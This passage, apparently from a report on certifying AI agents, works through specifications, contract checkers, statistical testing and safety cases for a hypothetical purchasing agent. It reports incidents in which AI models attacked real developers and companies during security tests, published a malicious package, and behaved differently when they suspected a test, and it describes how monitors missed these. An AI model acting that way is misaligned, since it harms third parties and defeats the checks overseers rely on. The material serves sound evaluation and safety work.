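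The formula therefore leaves the most important decision to whoever chooses *b*₁. If a company assumes its car can brake at 6 m/s² and it manages only 4 on a wet road, the car could keep the 24-metre gap its programmed rule requires and, in the worst case, still hit the one in front at about 45 km/h. Assuming 4 everywhere is safer, but in heavy traffic other drivers will keep moving into a 43-metre gap. A certifier who approves a rule like this has to approve its assumptions too, and require the car to detect when they no longer hold.

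Formal rules also have to be written in terms of things that can be measured. The purchasing agent's spending and message limits are easy to express in numbers, but nobody has a formula for when its behaviour amounts to pestering a seller.

### Careful and reasonable conduct

Standards such as "reasonable" or "careful" conduct can cover cases that nobody foresaw. Britain's competent and careful driver is one such standard. A careful person would not have invented a sighting for the Philadelphia police, even if no rule had prohibited it.

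These standards rely on knowledge that people share but seldom write down. Fisher and colleagues note that people who write a system's requirements often assume any trained driver or pilot will behave professionally, and don't spell out what that involves. When software takes over the job, someone has to do so. They suggest starting with how people are licensed for the same work, including what the licence tests, which abilities are taken for granted, and when breaking a rule is justified.

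Licensing tests designed for people may need to change before they are used on agents. A written exam can show that a person understands a subject, because human memory is limited and the candidate has to reason. A program could memorise every answer without being able to apply any of them, so the examiner should test it in scenarios instead. Adapting human licensing tests is less useful for the purchasing agent. Nobody needs a licence to buy a washing machine, so the certifier would have to rely on consumer law, the marketplace's rules and common ideas of decency.

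An agent may also lack the information it needs to act as a careful person would. Anthropic has warned, in a passage that BGR quotes, that whistleblowing by an agent might be appropriate in theory but could go wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. An agent that finds signs of fraud may have only the files that one user chose to show it, whereas a careful employee can ask a colleague or look through another year's accounts.

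### Limits on how often an agent may fail

A probabilistic specification requires that the chance of a violation per task be below some number *p*, and that the evidence support this with a stated confidence, such as 95%. It suits a non-deterministic agent because it applies to the distribution of possible runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that traditional software specifications do not transfer directly to agents because developers steer agents with instructions in ordinary language and the agents' execution is partly random. Bhardwaj's framework, on which the paper builds, therefore defines compliance probabilistically rather than as yes or no, and also specifies how the agent should recover from a violation.

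Whether an agent meets a limit of this kind depends on which tasks the examiner chooses. Suppose an agent misleads one in 50 of the sellers who write in dialect, and no other sellers. If dialect writers make up 2% of the sellers in the test, the overall rate is one in 2,500 and the agent meets a limit of one in 1,000. If they make up 10%, the rate is one in 500 and it fails. The specification should therefore state the mix of tasks as well as the limit.

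A probabilistic limit also allows some violations. That may be tolerable for late replies, but the company should not need to allow any payments above the customer's limit, because separate software can refuse them all. *p* also has no meaning until a violation is defined, so a probabilistic limit always depends on one of the other forms.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues combine several forms of specification in a three-layer framework. The reactions layer makes quick, low-level adjustments, as an autopilot does. The rules layer contains explicit descriptions of required behaviour, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer contains abstract principles, often ranked by priority, for situations that the rules do not cover or where following them would be wrong. The equivalent for pilots is airmanship.

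For the purchasing agent, coping with a slow-loading page is a reaction, and a limit of four messages to each seller is a rule. If a seller mentions that she is in hospital, the agent would have to rely on principles.

The separation lets a certifier use different methods for each layer. If a component represents its rules and priorities explicitly, formal verification can show that it always applies them. Otherwise, examiners can test it in scenarios designed to make its rules conflict. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that is about to crash and can either cross a geofence (a virtual boundary) around an unpopulated area or come down among people. The drone should cross the geofence and tell air traffic control.

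Even lawyers can disagree about which rule should give way when two conflict. For example, Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that German law did not allow speeding to save a life, though a driver might think it obviously justified. The reasoning was that nobody should endanger one person to save another.

In a language-model agent, one network may handle all three layers, leaving no separate component for the examiner to inspect. The operator can put the rules in separate software, such as the envelope that holds the purchasing agent's spending caps. Someone must then decide whether the agent may override those rules when they conflict with its principles. If it may, an agent that has misunderstood its situation could override them too, and such misunderstandings do happen: one Claude model published a malicious package after concluding that the real internet was a simulation. A more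 cautious design would let the agent's principles add restrictions but not remove them, and would leave exceptions to a person.

Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to behave deals with some conflicts in advance. It sets a few hard constraints, including never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. For now, it also ranks not undermining human oversight above ethics, because current models may have flawed values or mistaken beliefs. An examiner can use this to judge some difficult runs, but the account gives little guidance on smaller matters, such as how long an agent may keep a seller waiting.

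### Contracts that software can check

Researchers have recently tried to turn parts of a specification into behavioural contracts that software can check. The idea comes from design by contract, an older software engineering method. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) gives a simple version, in which each agent has a named role and lists of the inputs it must receive before it starts and the outputs it must produce. For an agent that reviews code, the output might be a review log. Software can then check that the log exists, but not that the review is useful.

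*Agentic Behavior Engineering* adds the caller's authority, the evidence the agent must consult, the class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and limits that several contracts can share. *Agent Contracts* (2026) focuses on resources and time, and includes rules for budgets when one agent delegates work to others. Without such rules, an agent with a budget of 500 euros could give five helpers 500 euros each.

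*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks the sequence of an agent's tool calls. Each contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee that the agent must keep. In the paper's refund example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the agent must then issue refunds only within the authorised limit. Because the assumption and the guarantee are separate, an examiner can tell a mistake by the agent from a failure of the service it relied on.

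A contract consists of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the agent has used a certain tool or whether an amount exceeds a limit, connected over time by terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". ContrAgent converts the contract into a finite automaton, a program that moves between a fixed number of states as each action arrives. The automaton can block an action before it happens or grade the record of a finished run. It blocks only actions that would break the contract permanently. If a contract requires every refund request to eventually get a reply, a missing reply is pending until the session ends, when it becomes a failure.

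Even short contracts are easy to get wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent must not pay before the customer confirms, and an engineer writes this as "no payment until confirmation". In the logic that ContrAgent uses, "until" requires the confirmation to arrive eventually, so an agent that finds no suitable machine and buys nothing would violate the contract. The contract also stops restricting payments after the confirmation, so the agent could then pay three times. The engineer needs to allow runs without a purchase and limit payments to one.

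Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on four benchmarks and found it competitive with language-model judges and other safeguards. Its verdicts are reproducible, and its checks run orders of magnitude faster than those of the alternatives tested. Engineers can also analyse a library of contracts for conflicts before any agent runs. However, ContrAgent checks text by matching patterns, so it could not detect whether a message was cruel. It could establish that the agent used the payment tool before writing "I have paid", but only if the agent used wording the engineer had expected. It would have stopped the false police tip only if someone had thought to write a contract about tip forms.

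Frameworks also differ in who writes the rules. AgentBound, the system described in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), enforces policies that an agent's owner defines and signs cryptographically. The signature helps an auditor establish which policy was in force. But sellers do not own the agent, so the policy covers their interests only if the owner or a certifier includes them.

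### The test-oracle problem

Software testers use the term "oracle" for whatever decides whether a result is correct. A calculator's results can be checked against another calculator, which then serves as the oracle. An agent can buy a washing machine in thousands of acceptable ways, so its oracle might be a contract checker, a second language model, a panel of people or some mixture of these, and any of them can be wrong.

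When a limit is strict, even a small error rate in the oracle can give the wrong result. Suppose a language model judges 100,000 runs and wrongly flags one acceptable run in 1,000. It will report about 100 violations even if there were none, while the purchasing agent's limit allows only one. People could recheck those 100 runs in a few days. Missed violations are more serious, because nobody rechecks the runs that passed. If the judge misses half of all serious harms, an agent that causes two per 100,000 tasks will appear to cause one. Xiao and colleagues add that verdicts from language-model judges vary between attempts and are hard to reproduce, particularly on safety.

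People also change their minds about the same runs. When Claude models broke into real companies during security tests, Anthropic first attributed this to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic also faulted the models' reasoning, concluding that they tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

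Examiners sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about what they should value. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a research scenario in which Claude overruled a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive. Claude may have acted ethically, but Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, told the Bureau that even so "this is clearly an example of AI out of control". Claude would pass if examiners scored its motives but fail if they scored its obedience to people.

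The purchasing agent's logs may not show the harm, which is a further problem for its oracle. A seller who turned down another buyer after a misleading message might complain only weeks later, and to the marketplace. The certifier should therefore collect sellers' reports as well as transcripts. It could also have two people judge a sample of runs separately and publish how often they disagree. If they disagree on 2% of runs, the specification is not yet precise enough to support a limit of one in 100,000.

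### A specification for the purchasing agent

A short specification for the purchasing agent might read as follows. The numbers are invented, like those in its operating envelope.

1. In its first message to a seller, the agent says that it is software acting for a customer.
2. It states as fact only what the record of the task supports.
3. It sends a seller at most four messages in one task, all through the marketplace.
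4. It reserves at most one item at a time, and cancels the reservation within ten minutes of a decision not to buy.
5. It pays at most once, never above the customer's limit, and above 100 euros only after the customer has confirmed that payment.
6. It passes a seller's address or bank details only to the customer and the payment service.
7. It completes at least 80% of tasks for which a suitable item is available.
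8. Where no other rule applies, it behaves as a careful and considerate buyer would.
9. If rules conflict, it stops, cancels any reservation and tells the customer.
10. It causes serious harm to other users in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, with 95% confidence.

Software can enforce the limits on messages, reservations and payments. The completion target keeps the agent from satisfying the other rules by never buying anything. A human has to judge whether the agent treats sellers considerately.

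Suppose a seller agrees to deliver a washing machine at six on Friday, with payment on arrival, and the agent has used its four messages to arrange this. At four o'clock the customer changes her mind, and the agent cancels the reservation within ten minutes. But the seller has already loaded the machine into a borrowed van and does not check the marketplace before he leaves. A considerate buyer would message him again, but the agent has no messages left. It stops and tells the customer, which does not help because she already knows, and the seller drives across town for nothing.

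This gap is easy to close once someone notices it. The company could exempt cancellations from the message limit, as long as they contain no new offer. It would also have to exempt them from the daily limit on messages to each seller.

In another task, a man is clearing his late mother's flat and asks the agent what her washing machine is worth. The agent has found that similar machines sell for about 220 euros, but it replies that it can offer 90, and he accepts. The agent has made no false statement and kept within every numerical limit. The seller's loss of about 130 euros is also below the 200-euro threshold for serious harm.

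Examiners would disagree about whether the agent behaved as a careful and considerate buyer. Some would call its conduct ordinary haggling, while others would say that it took advantage of a grieving man who had asked for help. A rule that the agent must answer such questions honestly would protect him, but it would also make the agent work against the customer who is paying for it. Engineers cannot resolve this with more precise wording until someone decides how much an agent owes the person on the other side of a sale.

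### Complete and bounded specifications

Both cases seem to support the claim that a complete specification is impossible. The next seller may raise something that neither the company nor the certifier has considered, and every new rule can conflict with the old ones. Fisher and colleagues also think that nobody can yet turn general recommendations, such as requiring a high level of transparency, into formal rules that software can check.

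Certification has only ever needed a bounded specification, not a complete one. A bounded specification covers the situations inside the operating envelope and gives the agent something safe to do in any other situation. For example, a certifier can require a delivery drone to stay within a certain area and land if it loses its connection, even though nobody has specified everything the drone might encounter.

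This reply is sound as long as the agent can recognise the boundary and has a safe way to stop. Unlike a lost connection, an unusual social situation is not easy to detect, and there is no sign that Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the police form differently from a form on any random webpage. Stopping can also do harm, as it did to the seller with the van. The fallback therefore needs its own tests, including some that trigger it in the middle of a transaction, when someone else is relying on the agent.

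A bounded specification is therefore realistic for the purchasing agent's payments, reservations and use of personal data, because these pass through a few tools that separate software can control. It is much less realistic for free conversation with strangers. A certifier could approve the agent for shops with fixed prices while examiners study how it negotiates. Alternatively, the company could limit the agent to a few dozen approved sentences when it writes to private sellers. The agent would negotiate less well, but people could review every sentence in advance, including its reply to a seller who asks what his machine is worth.

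## What testing can show before deployment

The purchasing agent's specification limits serious harm to fewer than one case in 100,000 tasks, shown with 95% confidence. If the company runs 3,000 trial purchases and finds no serious harm, the agent could still be causing serious harm a hundred times more often than the limit allows.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the agent causes a serious harm on one task. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The certifier wants to know how large *p* could be without making a clean trial very surprising. At 95% confidence, "very surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, so the largest *p* still in play satisfies

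(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that an agent with a harm rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing a trial of this size without a harm. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safer than 3/*n*.

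After 3,000 clean runs, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 1,000. At a million tasks a month, that would mean 1,000 serious harms, when the limit is ten. Showing that the agent meets the limit takes about 300,000 clean runs.

Running 300,000 test purchases is less daunting for software than for a physical machine. If each purchase takes six minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent can finish them in 30 hours. Finding that many realistic sellers and judging what happened to them is much harder. If the certificate applies the same limit separately to sellers who write in a second language, the company needs 300,000 runs with those sellers alone. It may also have to start the count again for a new model version.

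An agent that only just meets the limit will almost always fail this trial. With a true rate of exactly one in 100,000, it would cause three harms on average and has only a 5% chance of causing none. An agent ten times as safe has a 74% chance of causing none. The company could plan a trial that tolerates one harm, but that would take about 474,000 runs. It must not discard a failed trial and start again. In 20 attempts, the borderline agent has a 64% chance of at least one clean trial, so the certifier needs to see every trial.

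By the same arithmetic, even a low failure rate makes a failure likely over enough tasks. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 in a row. An agent whose rate of serious harm is at the purchasing agent's limit has the same chance of completing 100,000 tasks, about three days' work, without causing serious harm.

### Airliners and driverless cars

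Testing cannot show that the purchasing agent meets its limit of one severe event per billion tasks. That would take three billion runs without a severe event, or 250 years of the company's full traffic.

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that statistical testing cannot show that software is reliable enough for an airliner. Supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours would take about 342,000 years of failure-free running on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand.

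Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid so much testing. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix faults, but this still takes far too many tests to establish such low failure rates. They can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another may still work. If each version fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, two versions fail together once in 100 million. But no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates, and experiments with multiple versions had already given reason to doubt it.

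Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, and the maker would have replaced the software long before then.

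Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so Kalra and Paddock's fleet could show in about two months that it matched human drivers on injuries. A certifier can use common harms as early evidence about rare ones, as long as they have the same causes. The purchasing agent's abandoned reservations may be some evidence of how well it keeps track of its promises, but they are almost no evidence of whether a planted instruction could make it defraud hundreds of people.

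These figures are also optimistic, because the rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, the trial resembles real use, examiners notice every harm, and the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### When 300,000 runs count as 6,000

A company short of test material might write 3,000 scenarios and run each one 100 times. If the agent handles a scenario well once, it will probably do so again, so the later runs add less than the early ones. With *m* runs of each scenario and a correlation *ρ* between them, *n* runs are worth roughly

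*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the company's 300,000 runs are worth about 5,900, and they support a limit of only about one in 2,000. Anthropic met this problem when it studied the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. It noted that sampling the same points in the run again would add very little precision.

Runs can also be correlated because they happen at the same time. If the agent fails only on the one day in 100 when a website changes its date format, a 30-hour trial will probably miss the failure. Spreading the same number of purchases over three months would be a better test.

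### Whether the scenarios resemble real use

Because the measured rate of harm depends on the mix of tasks, the choice of scenarios matters as much as the number of runs.

Test designers often start by imagining users, such as an impatient customer or a fraudster, and putting each of them in various situations. Tuan and Sanyal, whose certificate for business agents covers only one version, proposed starting with the rules the agent must obey. They store an industry's concepts, regulations and limits in an ontology, a structured map of a field that software can read. From this map, a program writes at least two scenarios for each regulation, one in which the agent should apply it correctly and one in which the agent should spot a violation. If a regulation sets a threshold, such as the 10,000 dollars above which American banks must report a cash transaction, the program adds cases just above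 and just below it. It also writes attacks on each action the agent may take, and scenarios that test business calculations.

The researchers compared four ways of prompting a language model to write scenarios. The simplest prompt gave the model only the agent's role and industry. The second added imagined users and categories of scenario. The third gave the model passages of text from the ontology, and the fourth gave it the ontology with its structure intact. The researchers held back 30% of the ontology so that they would not just be testing the model on material they had given it.

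The pilot covered financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare in five combinations of industry and American or Vietnamese rules. It produced 1,800 scenarios, which the researchers checked against 125 requirements from the original regulations and 25 faults they had planted. Scenarios based on the ontology covered 48.3% of the requirements, and those based on imagined users covered 33.1%. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0006 after correction). The difference also appeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with three families of language model and 5,400 scenarios in total.

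The ontology's lead over the simplest prompt and over plain passages of text was less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. This correction requires stronger evidence for each result when researchers make several comparisons, since each comparison is another chance to mistake a random difference for a real one. With five comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one such error is about 23%. The study therefore gives good evidence that imagined users are a poor basis for testing compliance, but only weak evidence that a company needs an ontology to do better.

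Even the best method missed more than half of the requirements. The coverage figure measures how many requirements the tests address, so it does not show that an agent that passes the tests is safer. A language model judged which requirements each scenario tested, and Tuan and Sanyal leave a comparison with human judges for later work. The purchasing agent poses a further problem because no regulation covers most of what annoys or misleads a private seller.

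### Harms that examiners miss

If examiners catch a share *s* of serious harms and find none in *n* runs, the trial supports an upper limit of 3/(*ns*) on the rate of serious harm, with 95% confidence. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 runs with no recorded harm if examiners catch every harm, and 600,000 if they catch half. The company will usually have to guess *s*, because it does not know how many harms the examiners missed.

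Anthropic's review of its own security tests shows how easily a search can miss an incident. Its first scan of about 141,000 records relied on AI agents to find the relevant ones, and overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these runs only in August, while gathering records for METR, the outside investigator. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

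One way to estimate *s* is to plant known harms in the records and count how many the examiners find. If they find 90 of 100, *s* is probably near 0.9, at least for harms like the planted ones. It could be much lower for harms that leave no trace in the records.

### An audit that gave no warning

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour to be roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In September 2026, after looking more closely at the incidents in its own tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that contained mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the rules. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

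A short trial might have missed the problem. The runs that went wrong lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found that the model became harder to stop as it went on. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An examiner who tempts the purchasing agent to break a rule immediately after giving it the rule would therefore overestimate how reliably it obeys.

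The AISI test in which Mythos 5 pressed a stranger to accept malicious code allowed a more direct comparison between models. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* and UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*. Both organisations had rerun models from points in the original record of the test to see what they would do.

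In Anthropic's replays from one point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to say that real people could be harmed, the rate fell to 13%, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model gave up in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

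AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result using a different method. When an agent's record grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the malicious code and added up to 16 facts showing that its target was an unrelated person on the real internet. A simulator generated the responses to everything the model did next, so nobody was at risk.

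After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every run with all 16 edits in place. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. A certifier who interviews an agent about its rules may therefore learn little about how it will act halfway through a task.

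### Tests that the model recognises

AISI then tested whether the incident was isolated. It ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
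| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models that Anthropic had rated as roughly comparable scored 60% and 8% on this test, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its record and might have gone further in a longer test. GPT-5.5 scored perfectly, but mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical. It might do worse if attacking were easier or if it were slightly more skilled. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the models' stated reasons as indicative only, since models often gave several.

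Anthropic's newer models appear to be a great improvement. But they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect the limits they have been given. AISI therefore says that it cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the better conduct. In September, Anthropic had already suggested that changes to its training had reduced biased reasoning across its models, because adding more alignment exercises reduced such reasoning on a test it had held back. Training and awareness of being tested could each explain part of the improvement.

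Test scores alone cannot establish how safe a model will be in use if it may recognise when it is being tested. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but recognises 98% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would misbehave in 0.2% of tests. A second model never recognises a test and misbehaves in 0.2% of all cases, real or simulated. Both models get the same score, but the first misbehaves 50 times as often in use.

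The certifier could count only the runs in which the agent did not notice the test, provided it could tell which runs those were. If the purchasing agent noticed in 43% of its 300,000 clean runs, the other 171,000 would support a limit of one in 57,000. But an agent may suspect a test without writing that down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 directly what the test was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than its reasoning during the task suggested. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the lack of any stated suspicion during the task is only weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

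The test runs in which a model doesn't notice it is being tested may also be the least important. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests. This was most common in the most important scenarios, such as those about resisting shutdown.

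In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored high for evaluation awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A high score means that researchers examining the model's inner workings saw signs that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report how much the choices changed or in which direction. Without that information, outsiders cannot correct the audit's results for evaluation awareness.

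Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in deployment. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% might exaggerate what it would do to real people. But Mythos 5 attacked a real developer after telling itself he was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad conduct seriously even when the model suspects a simulation. The certifier can treat a violation in a test as good evidence against an agent, while giving little weight to a clean run if the agent recognised the test.

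Making tests safer could make them easier for agents to recognise. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest security tests after the incident, and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access, monitoring runs live and reconsidering how it designs tests. Kumari reports that Meta has said it will stop using real companies' names in its scenarios. These precautions are sensible, but an agent that finds no working internet and only fictional companies has two more clues that it is being tested.

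### Making fewer tests go further

The rule of three uses no information about the agent except its trial results. A certifier who knows more about the agent can use fewer runs.

Suppose serious harm is possible in only 1% of purchases, such as those in which the agent handles a private seller's address or pays by bank transfer. A limit of one in 100,000 across all purchases is then equivalent to one in 1,000 within that group, so 3,000 clean runs on those purchases would be enough. But the company also has to show that the other 99% are harmless, and showing this through testing would require most of the original 300,000 runs.

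Simulation makes it easy to concentrate on difficult cases. A simulator can produce a thousand sellers in hospital or a payment service that fails at the worst moment. Engineers can also rewind a run and change one fact to see what caused a mistake, as Anthropic and AISI did. The results depend on how closely the simulator resembles a real marketplace. If a language model plays the sellers, they may all be more patient and write more clearly than real ones. Engineers can check by running the same few hundred tasks with paid human sellers and comparing the results.

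Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property for every possible input, so the result does not depend on the number of test runs. Tuan and Sanyal explain that it does not work for a whole agent. Existing proofs about neural networks mostly show that a single network gives stable answers, and cannot establish that an agent will never approve a loan above some limit. The usual methods for verifying systems of several agents need a precise description of how each agent moves from one state to the next, and no such description exists for a language model.

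The separate software that handles the purchasing agent's payments is small enough to verify. A proof could show that no sequence of requests makes it pay twice or exceed the customer's limit. The proof would hold even if an attacker had taken over the model. But it would not rule out a payment within the limit to a fraudulent seller, and it would hold only if the bank's system behaved as the engineers assumed.

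Runtime limits, such as the purchasing agent's spending caps, control the agent while it works. Nvidia's proposed platform, which Kumari describes, enforces such rules from outside the model and adds a hardware monitor separate from the agent's computer.

In principle, runtime limits could cut the testing needed from 300,000 runs to 3,300. Suppose a separate guard blocks 99% of the agent's harmful actions. The company then has to show only that the agent attempts a serious harm in no more than one task in 1,000, which takes 3,000 clean runs. By the same rule, it could show that the guard misses no more than 1% of harmful actions by having it block 300 harmful attempts in a row.

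The calculation multiplies two failure rates, which, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, is valid only if the guard's failures are independent of the agent's. When Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its own incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because they too accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. A guard for the purchasing agent should therefore check the details of what the agent is about to do, such as the amount, the recipient and the text of the message, and ignore the agent's justification.

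### A safety case in eight stages

No single kind of evidence described here fully covers the purchasing agent, so someone has to make a safety case, which combines the evidence and shows that it leaves out nothing important. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York, 2026) describes one way to build a safety case for autonomous systems in general, including self-driving cars and medical devices.

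The argument begins with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. It then divides into a claim about the system inside its defined operating context and another about what happens if it leaves that context. Developers support both claims by working through eight stages, each of which produces evidence and a ready-made pattern of argument to put it in. For the purchasing agent, they might look like this:

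1. **Operating context.** The developers define what the system may do by itself, the conditions it will work in and typical scenarios, then check that the definitions match reality. The operating envelope would supply much of this, but someone would also have to study how private sellers actually behave.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** They list the system's interactions with its surroundings, analyse each decision it makes, and work out which decisions could be dangerous in which circumstances. Telling a seller "I'll take it" is harmless until the customer changes her mind.
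3. **Safe operating concept.** They specify how the system must operate to avoid or reduce those hazards. One rule might be that the agent never commits a seller to an expense before the customer has confirmed.
4. **Safety requirements.** They turn the concept into requirements that engineers can build and test, such as cancelling a reservation within ten minutes.
5. **Design.** At each level of detail, they show that the design meets the requirements and explain the choices they made. This is where the company would justify putting the payment limits in separate software.
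6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for ways in which that design could itself fail dangerously, and add protection. If the reservation service goes down, for instance, the agent may be unable to cancel.
7. **Operation outside the context.** They show that the system can recognise the boundary, cross it safely in both directions and keep risk to a minimum while it is outside. For the agent, this covers stopping in the middle of a purchase.
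8. **Verification.** They choose a strategy for checking the system, justify it, carry it out and add the results to the argument. The trial runs, simulations and proofs all belong here.

Hawkins and colleagues also ask for arguments about confidence. A developer who claims to have dealt with every hazard on the list must separately argue that the list is complete enough. For the trial purchases, the developer would have to explain why the scenarios resemble real use, and estimate how many harms the examiners missed and how often the agent recognised that it was in a test. An assessor could then challenge each assumption separately instead of accepting or rejecting a single number.

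SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, along with the legal and ethical choices behind it. It deals with one system at a time and does not explicitly cover the extra risks of several systems working together, so a thousand agents that each comply could still crash a payment service. It covers only the work done before deployment.

A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong. Before its incidents, Anthropic could have argued in good faith that its security tests were safe because the models had no internet access. That premise was false, and the rest of the argument would have depended on it. An assessor should therefore check the most important assumptions directly, for example by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

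A good safety case could probably support the claim that the purchasing agent causes no more than one serious harm in 100,000 tasks when it buys from shops with fixed prices, where separate software controls most of what can go wrong. The case for haggling with private sellers would depend much more on trial runs, and therefore on the assumption that the agent treats test sellers as it would real ones. A limited release could provide better evidence, but real sellers would bear the risk while the company collected it.

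## Waivers, exemptions and interim approvals

The company could let its agent deal with some private sellers before the evidence for full approval is complete, to find out how the agent treats them. Regulators of aircraft and cars often grant early or exceptional permissions, though they don't always name them consistently. If a permission relaxes a rule, something has to replace the protection the rule gave, and if it is only granted early, it has to expire.

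### Seven kinds of permission

| Permission | Rule it relaxes | What replaces the rule | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | A named rule, for one operator or operation | Conditions written for that operation | On a stated date, or when the authority withdraws it |
| Exemption | One or more rules, for a product, a company or a class of companies | Usually a finding that safety is at least equal, plus conditions | On a stated date, sometimes with a cap on numbers |
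| Special condition | None, because the existing rules do not cover a new design feature | Extra requirements for that design | It stays part of the design's approval |
| Finding of equivalent safety | The letter of one requirement | Another feature that protects people equally well | It lasts as long as the approved design |
| Experimental permit | The need for a full certificate before use | Limits on purpose, place and passengers | When the permit expires or the experiment is over |
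| Regulatory sandbox | It varies, and may be only the usual penalties | A plan agreed with the regulator, and close supervision | On the date in the plan |
| Interim approval | The need to complete the evidence first | Caps on time, place or volume, with monitoring | When full approval arrives or time runs out |

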